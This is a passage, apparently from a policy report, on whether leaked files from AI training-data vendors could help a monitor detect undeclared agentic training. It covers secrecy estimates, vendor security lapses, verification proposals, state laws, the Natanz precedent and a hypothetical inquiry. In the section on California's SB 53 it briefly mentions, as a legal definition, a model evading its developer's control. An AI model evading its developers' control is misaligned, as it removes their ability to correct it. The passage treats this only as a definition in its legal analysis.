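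Readers know the client in 14 of the 16 episodes (0.88), well above the 0.7 in the calculation. That share is inflated because a reporter who can't tell whose project a file describes has much less of a story, and probably often drops it. Every rate taken from known cases has the same problem, since there is no list of the projects that stayed secret.

The 0.5 for recognizable content may be too high. None of the three episodes closest to agentic training, Chordus and OpenAI's two collections of work tasks, clearly showed it. If all three projects were agentic and each had an even chance of showing it, there was a one in eight chance that none would. With 0.2 in place of 0.5, the chance of catching at least one of 20 projects falls from 29 to about 13 percent. However, some of the three may not have been agentic, and those would not be evidence of how often agentic content is recognizable.

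All 14 named clients are American, and so are the publications that broke the stories. The absence of Chinese clients could reflect bias or chance. If five American developers each spend Hovde's $1 billion, the $500 million a year that Chinese labs reportedly spend with American vendors is about one dollar in 11. If 14 leaks were drawn at random in proportion to spending, the chance that none would involve a Chinese client would be about one in four.

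There are other reasons to expect leaks to underrepresent Chinese developers, though. Chinese labs presumably buy data in China too, and contractors there would have to find a reporter willing to publish a leak. American reporters mostly write in English for readers who use ChatGPT and Gemini, so a contractor in Manila or Nairobi with a story about a little-known client has fewer places to take it. The chance that someone finds and publishes files from a Chinese developer's project is probably well below 0.2, so the absence of leaks is correspondingly weaker evidence that no such project exists.

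### Estimating how long secrets last

Another approach is to estimate how often people who share a secret reveal it, without considering the individual steps. In the best-known attempt, *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) wanted to show that large conspiracies, such as a faked Moon landing, would soon be exposed.

Grimes assumes that each of *N* people who know a secret has the same small chance *p* of leaking it in a year, by accident or on purpose, and that one leak exposes it. The chance of at least one leak in a year is φ = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. Grimes treats φ as a constant rate, so the chance of exposure within *t* years is *L* = 1 − exp(−*t*φ).

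He estimated *p* from three secrets that came out, assuming that each had at least an even chance of being exposed by then. The first was PRISM, an internet surveillance program at America's National Security Agency (NSA), which the contractor Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. Grimes used the agency's whole staff of 30,000 and six years of secrecy, which gives a *p* of about 4 in a million. The Tuskegee experiment, in which American health officials left Black men's syphilis untreated, gives almost the same figure. A scandal over bad forensic evidence at the FBI involved about 500 people and gives 245 in a million, about 60 times the PRISM figure.

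Grimes chose the lowest figure to favor the conspirators. Even so, he found that a secret needing constant upkeep could involve at most 1,257 people if its chance of exposure over ten years was to stay below 5 percent.

The paper had a mathematical error. When the number of people who know a secret fell as they died or left, the calculated chance that the secret had ever come out eventually went down, which is impossible. Grimes had applied the rate at the end of the period to all the years before it. Three days after publication, nmrqip (2016) pointed out the problem in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a comment on the journal's website. Five weeks after publication, Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced *t*φ with the sum of the rates over the whole period. His main results assumed a constant number of people, so they didn't change.

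The correction matters for contractors because many leave and still remember what they saw. Suppose a project always has 3,500 contractors but replaces all of them every six months. Using the lowest *p*, the corrected formula gives roughly a 15 percent chance of exposure after three years, compared with 4 percent when counting only the 3,500 working at any one time.

Even after the correction, the formula never gives more than a 63 percent chance of exposure in the first year, however many people know the secret, because φ is a probability and cannot exceed 1. The result also depends on the unit of time. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, counted in weeks and found that a secret shared by 2.1 million telecom workers would have an even chance of exposure within 5 weeks. The yearly version gives 36 weeks for the same group. Using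 the expected number of leaks, *Np*, as the rate avoids both problems and gives about 4 weeks. For small groups, φ and *Np* are nearly identical.

Critics have mostly objected to the inputs. In the same discussion on the journal's website, the commenter mjrobbins argued that nobody could draw a general value of *p* from three cases when one was more than 50 times the others. The paper's handling editor, Chris Bauch, replied that three estimates were better than none and that Grimes had used the lowest. That is a reasonable defense for showing that a faked Moon landing is implausible, but it doesn't help someone estimate whether a secret will last two years or twenty.

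The fullest critique is Hagen's *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022). Hagen mainly objects that Grimes estimated *p* only from secrets that came out, and nobody can count the ones that didn't. Grimes had acknowledged that this might make his estimate too high, but thought his other choices more than compensated. Hagen also objects that Grimes dated the Tuskegee experiment from the 1940s, when penicillin became available, although the doctors had been deceiving the men since 1932. Hagen is right about the ethics, but using 40 years instead of 25 lowers the Tuskegee estimate of *p* only from 4.2 to 2.6 in a million.

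Hagen's point about who knows a secret is more damaging. Most of the NSA's 30,000 employees probably didn't know about PRISM, so Grimes's *p* is a rate per employee, not per person who knew the secret. That may not matter much when applying *p* to another institution, unless the share of employees who know the secret there is very different, in which case it matters a great deal.

### Contractors and Grimes's formula

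The table applies the formula to three workforces for one year, using Grimes's lowest and highest values of *p*, as if every contractor knew the secret.

| Workforce | People | Lowest *p*, published formula | Lowest *p*, rate of *Np* | Highest *p*, published formula | Highest *p*, rate of *Np* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A project the size of Stagecraft | 3,500 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 44% | 58% |
| Mercor's working contractors | 30,000 | 11% | 12% | 63% | over 99% |
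| Scale's contractors | 240,000 | 47% | 63% | 63% | over 99% |

A monitor cares about whether one developer is training agents across many kinds of work, and almost no contractor knows that. Many don't even know who the client is. A contractor who writes refund tasks might guess that some model will learn to issue refunds, but would know nothing about another project on tax returns. It would therefore be naive to conclude from the table that a vendor as large as Scale could hardly keep a client's agentic training secret for more than a year or two.

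Grimes counts only people with adequate knowledge of a deception towards *N*. For a whole program of agentic training, that might be 100 managers at the vendor and the client, and the formula then gives a chance of exposure of between 0.04 and 2.4 percent a year. The answer depends almost entirely on *N*, which no outsider can find out.

The assumption that one leak is enough also fails for contractors, since each can reveal only a fragment. Even people who knew much more have failed to expose a secret by talking. Hagen points out that Mark Klein, a technician at AT&T, alleged in 2006 that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. His account reached the press and Congress, but little came of it until Snowden produced documents. The Manhattan Project, which helped to develop the practice of dividing secret work into compartments, led to more than 1,500 leak investigations,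 according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014), but the public didn't learn about the atomic bomb until the United States used it.

A contractor may have no reason to leak agentic work. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that at least 87 percent of whistleblowers reported wrongdoing for apparently moral reasons. The cases came from public lists of notable whistleblowers, so they also leave out whistleblowers nobody noticed. Even so, a contractor is probably more likely to report a rule that seems dangerous or dishonest than a task about using a calendar.

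But contractors have less reason to be loyal than NSA employees do. Many work for a few weeks, and some already discuss their projects on public forums. They could easily leak at a higher rate than Grimes's lowest figure.

The known worker disclosures allow a crude estimate of how often contractors leak. There were about seven between July 2023 and September 2026, counting Stagecraft. If vendors had 300,000 contractors in total throughout, that is about 7 disclosures per million contractors a year, not far above Grimes's 4 in a million. The workforce figure is a guess, and if most of those contractors were inactive, the rate among active ones would be several times higher. The seven disclosures covered everything that contractors thought worth telling a reporter, from low pay to private chats. None clearly described an agent being trained, so the rate for that secret must be lower, but seven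 disclosures are too few to show by how much.

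## Do leaks dry up once vendors are caught?

Scale AI and Surge AI restricted access to their open files after reporters found them, and no similar case at a vendor has surfaced since July 2025. But contractors kept talking to reporters in 2026, and thieves got into Mercor, so any improvement in security was limited.

### How Scale and Surge responded

More than two days after Business Insider raised the problem with Scale, the 300-page document was still online. Scale may have hesitated because locking the file would have left contractors without instructions mid-job. After the story appeared on 24 June 2025, the company disabled public sharing and gave contractors access individually, which took more clerical work than using open links.

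Surge was quicker, but it seems to have fixed only what reporters pointed out. It took down its safety guidelines when Inc. contacted it, and it locked its files about Anthropic only after Business Insider asked about them. By the time Business Insider's story ran, Scale's open links had been in the news for a month. If Surge had checked its own sharing settings when the Scale story broke, it would probably have found both sets of files.

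AI developers make the same mistake. In March 2026, nine months after the Scale story, Fortune (2026) found that Anthropic had left a store of unpublished documents unsecured. Many were old banners and logos for blog posts, but some described an unreleased model as the most capable Anthropic had trained. Anthropic secured the files after Fortune told it about them, blamed a problem with its content management system, and described the material as "early drafts of content considered for publication".

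The quiet since July 2025 is weak evidence that vendors have locked their files. Nearly everything known from the open files at Scale and Surge came out between 13 June and 23 July 2025, but some of those files had probably been open for more than a year before anyone wrote about them. Reporters may have stopped looking. Scale's new access rules are better evidence, but they cover only one company. Dozens of others sell training data or environments, and little is known about how they share files with contractors.

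### Why clients left Scale

Google, OpenAI and xAI had already paused work with Scale before the 24 June story, so the open files weren't the reason. Meta's investment explains most of the pullback. Ada Derana's *Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal* (2025), a copy of a Reuters report, says that Google had planned to pay Scale about $200 million that year but spent the week of the deal talking to Scale's competitors. Microsoft was also pulling back, and xAI was looking to leave. Five people told Reuters that Meta's rivals feared Scale could expose their research priorities to Meta. The fear was reasonable, because clients often give Scale proprietary data and prototype products to work on.

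Right after the Meta deal, OpenAI's finance chief signaled that the company would keep working with Scale. Days later, according to Fortune, a spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI was leaving and said it had been winding down the work since before the deal because it needed more expertise than Scale could provide. Fortune also reported that OpenAI had shifted to building models that reason and agents that carry out tasks with little input from users. The change of vendor therefore gave the public a hint about what OpenAI was training without anyone leaking a project file.

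Clients' fear of exposure gives vendors a strong reason to be careful. Google spent about $150 million with Scale in 2024, or 17 percent of Scale's $870 million in revenue, and controlling access to some documents costs far less than losing a client of that size. But Scale's competitors were mainly offering independence from Meta, which is not the same as good security. Turing's chief executive told Reuters that neutrality was now "essential", and Handshake's said demand had tripled overnight. OpenAI had been relying more on newer vendors such as Mercor, and the following March thieves broke into Mercor's systems.

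Meta paused its work with Mercor after the breach and, Teiss reported, later ended the relationship, citing its security review. This is the clearest case of a client punishing a vendor over security. Losing Meta's business doesn't seem to have hurt Mercor much, since its valuation doubled between October 2025 and November 2026. Other vendors could reasonably conclude that they would survive a breach too.

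### Watching the contractors

Vendors now monitor their workers more closely. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) describes an August 2026 notice from Outlier, Scale's platform for contractors. On monitored projects, Scale captures a contractor's screen about once a minute and sometimes records video. The images can include other browser tabs, notifications and personal content. Scale deletes most images after seven days and can keep video for 90. It can suspend an account or withhold payment after an automatic detection, and in severe cases a single image is enough.

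Monitoring like this probably deters some contractors from copying files, but it isn't clear that Scale introduced it because of the leaks. The notice came 14 months after the story about the open files, and Scale also had a serious fraud problem. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI training work, including an advertisement illustrated with an Outlier dashboard. That trade also weakens the individual access that Scale introduced in 2025, because the person using an approved account may have bought it.

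On 27 October 2026, the Vienna-based privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. The group's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026) puts Outlier's freelance workforce at more than 900,000. That is nearly four times the 240,000 contractors reported in 2025, so it may include many people who registered but have little or no work.

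*Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) describes complaints alleging that advertising and analytics trackers follow contractors while they work, that the verification firm Persona repeatedly checks their faces and identity documents, and that Scale hasn't answered some contractors' requests for their own data. Two of the complaints went to Austria and one each to France, Italy and the Netherlands. Scale has no main office in the EU, so no single regulator takes the lead. The four regulators haven't ruled yet and could reach different conclusions.

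According to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026), the Dutch complaint relies on a record of one worker's network traffic on 22 May 2026, which showed connections to trackers associated with LinkedIn, Google and several analytics firms. The French complaint alleges that one analytics tool, Fullstory, logged cursor movements and typing. The researchers behind the complaints said such records could be used to replay a work session. Reuters saw references to as many as 19 trackers in the filings.

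Scale told Reuters that the allegations were "unfounded and inaccurate", and that it discloses its practices and requires contributors' consent. It said it uses the tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, pay people accurately and protect confidential project information. Contractors turn on the screen-recording tool themselves, and Scale said it does not sell their personal data or use it to train clients' models.

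The argument from consent is weaker than it sounds, at least for screen monitoring. Popular AI points out that Scale's own notice gives "legitimate interests", rather than consent, as the company's legal basis for that tool under the GDPR. This basis requires weighing a company's needs against people's rights. A contractor who refuses monitoring can still work on other projects, but loses the paid sessions on the monitored one.

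The trackers may also undermine the confidentiality that Scale says it is protecting. noyb alleges that they send page details to companies including Facebook and LinkedIn. Its lawyer Lisa Steinfeld Leiser asked, "Why should LinkedIn or Facebook know which tasks you're working on?" Scale's other clients have reason to be concerned too, because Facebook belongs to Meta. The details might be only web addresses full of meaningless numbers, but if they identify tasks, Scale would have been passing information about its clients' projects to one of their competitors.

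Mercor faces similar accusations in American courts. Bindley (2026), in *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data*, counted at least seven class actions in the weeks after the breach. The plaintiffs claim that Mercor monitored contractors' computers and shared the data with clients, trained AI models on recordings of job interviews, and trained clients' models on material that may belong to other companies. Mercor said it strongly disputed "the speculative claims in these lawsuits".

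The lawsuits also allege that the breach exposed screenshots of contractors' computers. If so, monitoring made the breach worse. A screenshot taken while someone works on a project may show the guidelines, the prompt and the answer from the client's model. At one screenshot a minute, a vendor that monitors a thousand contractors working 20 hours a week collects 1.2 million images a week. A vendor that takes screenshots to stop contractors from copying files creates another copy that an intruder can steal.

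### Moving the work inside

Developers can also avoid vendors. In June 2025, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, told Reuters that many AI labs wanted to hire their own data labelers to keep their data secure. Mercor sells technology for recruiting such people, so the claim also promoted his business, but it is consistent with the alarm over Meta's stake in Scale. In-house work, subcontracting and AI-generated tasks each leave less evidence outside the developer.

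In-house work can still become public, as happened with Meta's Model Compatibility Initiative. Meta introduced the program for its American employees in April 2026, and WIRED's *Meta Pauses Employee-Tracking Program Following Internal Data Leak* covers what followed. According to workers petitioning against it, the software recorded mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and what was on the screen. Meta gave employees a limited way to opt out only after they protested.

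In June, a Meta engineer warned colleagues that databases of this material had been open to anyone in the company. Meta said it had no indication that employees had improperly accessed the data, but it paused the program while it investigated. A former employee who had opposed the program called the lapse "a mess" and said workers had expected it.

Meta's executives had defended the recordings as necessary to train AI systems to operate software the way people do. That is agentic training, and Meta described it more plainly than any vendor's leaked files have, leaving no doubt about the client or the purpose. But the program was unusually easy to notice because it recorded Meta's own staff. A small team building practice software for a model wouldn't give thousands of colleagues a reason to object.

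### Who pays for the leaks

Leaks harm contractors first, by exposing their personal data. Scale's open spreadsheets revealed the email addresses of thousands of them. The lawsuits against Mercor concern facial biometrics and interview recordings, which do more lasting damage when stolen because a face, unlike a password, can't be replaced.

Clients lose trade secrets when their guidelines leak, and a rival that obtains them can skip some of the work of deciding what to teach its model and how to score it. Guidelines lose much of their value as they age. The Bard manuals would have helped a rival far more in 2023 than in 2025, while any guidelines stolen from Mercor's working systems would have been current.

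Some of this harm may extend beyond the companies, because stolen training material could help a less careful developer catch up. That should worry anyone who wants AI development to slow down or to stay with developers that take precautions. The same documents might also show the public that a developer was careless. A reporter can publish only the evidence of carelessness, while a thief has no reason to hold anything back.

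Contractors also lose income when a leak stops a project. When Meta paused its work with Mercor, contractors on Meta's projects couldn't log hours, through no fault of their own. Mercor's working contractors earn roughly $133 a day on average, so pausing a 500-person project would cost them about $67,000 a day in total. Employees of the client or the vendor would normally still draw a salary during the investigation.

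Worker disclosures generally do the least harm of any kind of leak. A contractor can describe a project to a reporter without handing over anyone's passport, and the reporter can leave out names. The Project Lily disclosure did show a reporter strangers' private conversations with ChatGPT, but 404 Media didn't print them. Mercor's contractors, by contrast, have no say in what the thieves do with their interviews.

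### Which leaks are likely to continue

Worker disclosures will probably continue, because access controls and screen monitoring don't stop people from describing their work afterwards. Workers in Britain, the United States and Australia spoke about Outlier for The Guardian's *Porn, dog poo and social media snaps*. Constant monitoring didn't keep them from talking, and it was one of their grievances. The complaints to European regulators also depended on workers willing to come forward.

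Most of the workers in The Guardian's report believed they had been training their own replacements, and one artist spoke of "internalised shame and guilt". Contractors on agentic projects might likewise talk about the work if they think the model will take over their jobs, even if they see nothing wrong with the project's guidelines. But they may be less able to give reporters documents if the vendor captures their screens every minute, so reporters would have more recollections and fewer guidelines.

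Breaches are likely to continue too. A vendor can restrict access to all its documents and still install tampered free software, as thousands of companies did in March 2026. Vendors are also collecting more material worth stealing, including the screenshots. The public may learn little from these thefts, since the Mercor breach revealed almost nothing about what Mercor's clients were training.

Accidental exposures are the type of leak most likely to become rarer, at least at vendors that have already been embarrassed. Scale has reason to avoid a second exposure of its project files, and large clients can insist on better controls. New vendors with a few dozen employees and tight deadlines may well repeat the mistake. If these exposures do stop, outsiders will lose their only source of routine files that nobody chose for their news value, and they will be less likely to learn about agentic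 projects.

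## Could a monitor rely on leaks?

A monitor could use leaks to decide where to look. But a lack of leaks wouldn't confirm that a developer was keeping a promise not to train agents, because a careful developer could break that promise without its files leaking.

### The case for relying on leaks

Far more people handle a vendor's files than build the model. Developers credited 287 contributors on GPT-4, 529 on Llama 3 and 1,254 on Gemini, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the think tank RAND. Project Stagecraft alone had at least 3,000 freelancers. The credited staff know much more about the model but presumably have much more to lose by talking.

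Because rival developers share vendors, a monitor that followed the half-dozen largest vendors would be watching much of what the leading American developers buy. Inspecting a developer's offices requires the company's cooperation or a legal order, but the monitor could read an open Google Doc without permission, since anyone with the link can open it.

Reporters have already shown that relying on leaks can work. Business Insider and Inc. found the open files at Scale and Surge within six weeks, without the power to demand documents. A monitor with ten full-time staff could be more systematic. It could track the project names that contractors mention on forums, compare job advertisements with leaked guidelines, and stay in touch with former contractors for years. It could also tell contractors what an agentic project looks like, since few of them would think to report one now.

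A law restricting agentic training might make leaks more common. A contractor who writes simulated refund tasks has nothing to report now, because the work is legal. If the law limited such work, the same tasks could be evidence of an offense, and the contractor might earn a reward for reporting them. The SEC, America's financial regulator, pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects. It has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*.

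### The case against

A monitor can't control when leaks happen. A regulator might have to decide by a set date whether a developer had kept its commitments, but files come out only when an angry contractor leaks them or a reporter happens to find them. They may describe an earlier model by the time they come out, as most of the dated files from Scale and Surge did.

By the earlier estimate, an absence of leaks should also lower an observer's suspicion only slightly. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) explain in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, that a government can show inspectors what a particular team is doing but has great difficulty showing that no other team exists.

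Inspectors can partly get around this when the thing they are tracking is finite. If they know how many AI chips a country has and can explain how it uses 95 percent of them, only 5 percent remain for anything hidden. Training data has no fixed total, because a developer can always make more with its own staff or its own models. A monitor that had seen every vendor contract still wouldn't know how much agentic training was unaccounted for.

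Someone could also plant a forged file. No known vendor leak looks forged, but forgers have had little to gain, since leaks have so far caused little more than embarrassment and some lost business. If a leaked file could start an investigation that delayed a competitor's release by three months, a convincing forgery would be worth a lot of money, and a document that strangers can edit would be a good place to plant it.

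The most serious problem is that developers can adapt. The vendors whose files leaked were protecting trade secrets from competitors, not hiding an offense from a regulator. A developer that expected a monitor to search vendors' files could move its agentic work in-house or choose a small vendor with strict controls. The monitor would then mostly catch developers with careless vendors, and those developers aren't necessarily the ones with the most to hide.

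These objections are strong against treating leaks as proof that developers are following a rule, but they matter much less if a monitor uses leaks as tips. One genuine set of guidelines that described an agent and identified the client would be enough reason to ask the developer questions, even if a hundred similar projects had stayed secret.

### What the verification proposals say

Researchers who study how governments could check compliance with an AI agreement focus mostly on chips, which are large, expensive and hard to make. But most proposals also include a role for people with inside knowledge.

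Harack and colleagues think that personnel-based checks could start quickly but are "less suitable to serve as an independent load-bearing aspect" of an agreement. A government could hide a violation from everyone inspectors were allowed to interview, put only loyal people on the project, or threaten their families. The researchers expect whistleblower systems to be useful in relatively open settings, such as academic research in open societies, but not for militaries or secret government projects. Data vendors are closer to the open setting because they recruit thousands of freelancers through public advertisements.

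Baker and colleagues are more hopeful. They propose six largely independent layers of verification, three of which are whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence work. They say it is unclear how well these would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. They treat open-source information, such as news reports and social media posts, as a supplement that a violator could get around. Press reports of vendor leaks would belong in that category.

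Their whistleblower program has two features that would suit data vendors. Employers would regularly send staff to a nearby office that the inspectors control, so nobody could tell from a visit who had made a report. Inspectors there would also show staff what their employer had declared and ask whether it matched their experience. Even a contractor who knew only one project could point out that work declared as "rating customer service replies" involved operating a copy of a shop's order system.

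*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) mentions "unintentional leaks", alongside spies and whistleblowers, as a way to learn how capable a secret AI project is. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI. Scher and Thiergart estimated that whistleblower programs and interviews could be ready within a year.

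MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would protect contractors and suppliers, as well as employees, who report violations, and would cancel any confidentiality agreement that prevented them from doing so. Credible information could lead to an inspection, and the host country would have to open the site within 24 hours. The United States and China would both have to approve each inspection, and no country would face more than 20 a year.

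*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, a June 2026 paper by MIRI's Aaron Scher, lists 28 possible verification mechanisms. Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most effective ways to detect covert projects.

None of these proposals appears to treat purchases of training data as evidence. Scher comes closest, suggesting that inspectors review the training data used on monitored chips, perhaps to check which subjects it covers. Scher also wants to stop high-quality reinforcement-learning environments from spreading to groups that might misuse them. But Scher suggests using financial records to find chip rentals and hiring. Baker and colleagues would check supplier records, but only those of companies that equip data centers.

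This gap is understandable, because the proposals are mainly about stopping dangerous models from being built, and data purchases are a poor guide to how dangerous a model will be. For a rule about agentic training, though, payments might be one of the better things to check. An auditor could see that a developer had paid $20 million to a company that sells only environments, and wouldn't need to read any rubrics, so the developer would keep most of its secrets. Checking payments would miss work done in-house, but it wouldn't depend on a vendor making a mistake.

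### What the law already requires

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require large developers to have an independent audit every year, which no other state requires.

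None of the three regulates data vendors. Mercor's revenue exceeds California's threshold, but it doesn't train models large enough to be covered. The three also don't require developers to disclose that they are training agents. SB 53 treats agents mainly as a source of danger, since its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades its developer's control. A developer could buy practice software for 50 occupations without telling California, provided it had assessed the risks as its framework promised.

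A more relevant California law is AB 2013. Since January 2026, it has required developers of generative AI systems to publish a summary of their training data, including its sources or owners and whether they bought or licensed it. The summary only has to be high-level, so a developer could probably comply by writing that it had bought some data from third-party vendors, without saying whether the data taught a model to hold a conversation or run a payroll.

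SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but its special protections cover employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, not a freelancer writing refund tasks for Scale. *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees*, published by the Whistleblowing International Network, recommends also covering contractors, subcontractors, unpaid advisers and interns, and letting them share trade secrets with oversight bodies. LawAI, a legal research group, argues more generally that employees often see wrongdoing well before the government does. Contractors know less than employees, but they see things that a developer's safety staff may never look at.

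European law is broader. The EU's whistleblower rules protect freelancers and suppliers' staff, and they cover reports of AI Act breaches. But a contractor in Vienna would be protected only for reporting a breach, and training an agent isn't one. The same problem would arise almost anywhere, because whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal or dangerous conduct. They do little for someone who reveals that a company is lawfully doing something the public might want to know about.

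Unlike leaks, audits and required disclosures happen on a known date and cover every developer above the threshold. But the information comes from the developer, so an auditor who asks for all contracts with data vendors has to trust that none are missing. A leak could reveal a missing contract because it doesn't come through the developer.

Leaks are therefore more useful when developers have to make declarations. Harack and colleagues point out that declarations make violations easier to find, because an inspector only has to find a discrepancy. SB 53 is already a small example, since it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer publicly stated that it never trained models to move money without human approval, and a vendor's leaked rubric awarded points for doing that, California's attorney general would have something specific to investigate.

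### How a disclosure led inspectors to Natanz

On 14 August 2002, an exiled Iranian opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, told reporters in Washington that Iran was secretly building nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak. The group described Natanz as a plant for making nuclear fuel. In December, the Institute for Science and International Security, a small Washington research organization, published satellite images and concluded that Natanz was meant to enrich uranium with gas centrifuges. Enrichment can produce fuel for a power station or, if taken much further, material for a bomb. The opposition group wanted to bring down Iran's government, and it is still unclear where it got its information.

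The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, could follow up because Iran had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections. In September its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, asked Iran's vice president about the reports and requested a visit. Iran agreed to one in October, then put it off until February 2003. When ElBaradei arrived, Iran acknowledged that it was building a pilot plant for about 1,000 centrifuges and a commercial plant for more than 50,000.

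Building the plants in secret may not have broken Iran's agreement with the agency. The terms at the time required Iran to hand over a new plant's design only 180 days before nuclear material entered it. That same month, Iran accepted a stricter rule that required it to report new plants as soon as it decided to build them.

Later checks revealed the clearer violations. Inspectors took swabs at Natanz and found particles of highly enriched uranium, although Iran had said it had not yet enriched any. They found more at Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran that Iran had renovated before letting them take samples. In October 2003, Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges with uranium there without telling the agency. In November, 15 months after the press conference, the agency reported that Iran had concealed its activities for many years, but that inspectors had not yet found evidence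 linking them to a weapons program. Much of the highly enriched uranium later appeared to have arrived on secondhand equipment from abroad.

The opposition group supplied a location and an incomplete description, and almost everything else came from people with authority to visit, ask questions and take samples. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes that the agency also used satellite images and documents from member governments when investigating Iran. Baker and colleagues write that the agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence services rather than its own work.

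Some of the opposition group's later claims about secret sites didn't hold up. A false claim may send inspectors on a wasted trip if they have access, but if nobody does, people can argue about it for years, much as they still argue about whether Project Bulba was training or evaluation.

Inspecting a data vendor would be harder than inspecting a nuclear site in one respect. Uranium leaves particles on walls and floors, so inspectors could tell what had happened in an Iranian workshop even after Iran renovated it, but an engineer can delete a simulated workspace completely. The closest equivalent to those particles might be the vendor's payment records, because thousands of contractors would have been paid for the work and would have their own bank statements. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines the agency's methods one at a time as possible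 models for AI.

### From a leaked file to a formal inquiry

Suppose a former contractor sends a monitor a link to a 40-page Google Doc about "Project Heron". Heron's contractors write tasks in which a model uses a copy of an accounting program to check and pay suppliers' invoices. Suppose also that the law requires large developers to declare any agentic training project worth more than $1 million, and that the monitor is a public office with the power to request documents from developers and vendors. No such law or office exists today.

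The office would first check whether the file was genuine. It would open the document at the vendor's own address, save the revision history, and ask two other contractors who had not seen the file to describe the project. If neither had heard of Heron, and an anonymous editor had added all the payment details the previous week, the office would end the inquiry.

The office would then ask whether Heron involved an agent. The guidelines describe a model that opens the program, compares each invoice with an order and makes a payment, after which an automatic check confirms that the right supplier has received the right amount. These details match all four signs of an agentic project. If the contractors had only been rating written advice about invoices, the office would close the file.

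Identifying the developer would be harder, because the guidelines mention only "the client". Perhaps a linked spreadsheet is titled with a developer's product name, and one contractor remembers seeing the same name in an error message. The office might then be 80 percent sure, which is enough for a private letter to the developer but not for a public accusation. If it had only the codename, it could ask the vendor who the client was.

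Next, the office would check whether the developer should have declared Heron and whether it had. If the vendor delivered 2,000 tasks at $1,000 each, the project cost $2 million, well over the threshold. The office would search the developer's declarations for accounting work of about that size, since the developer might have declared it under a different codename. If it found a match, the inquiry would end, and the office might tell the vendor to lock its files.

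If the monitor found nothing, it would ask the developer to explain. For ambiguous findings, Baker and colleagues put a request for clarification before a focused investigation or more intrusive checks. MIRI's draft treaty would give a government 36 hours to acknowledge such a request and five days to answer it. The monitor should ask only whether the developer ordered tasks from this vendor in which a model pays invoices, and what it used them for. The developer might reply that Heron wasn't its project, that it had declared Heron under another name, or that it had used the tasks only for evaluation.

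The office could check the first two replies against the vendor's contract and the developer's declarations. The claim about evaluation would be harder to check, because the same tasks can be used for evaluation or training. The office would open a formal inquiry if the records contradicted the reply or the developer refused to answer. Investigators could then interview the people who ordered the tasks and examine the developer's training logs to see whether Heron's tasks had been used in training. That would be a violation, but using them only for testing would not. If the logs showed a violation, the leaked document would hardly matter, because the logs would be better evidence.

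Under the laws in force in December 2026, the inquiry would end much earlier. A monitor could establish that the file was genuine, that it described an agent, and perhaps who the client was, and could still give the file to a reporter. But because the developer would have had no duty to declare Heron, an official would have nothing to investigate unless the project contradicted something the developer had said publicly about catastrophic risk.
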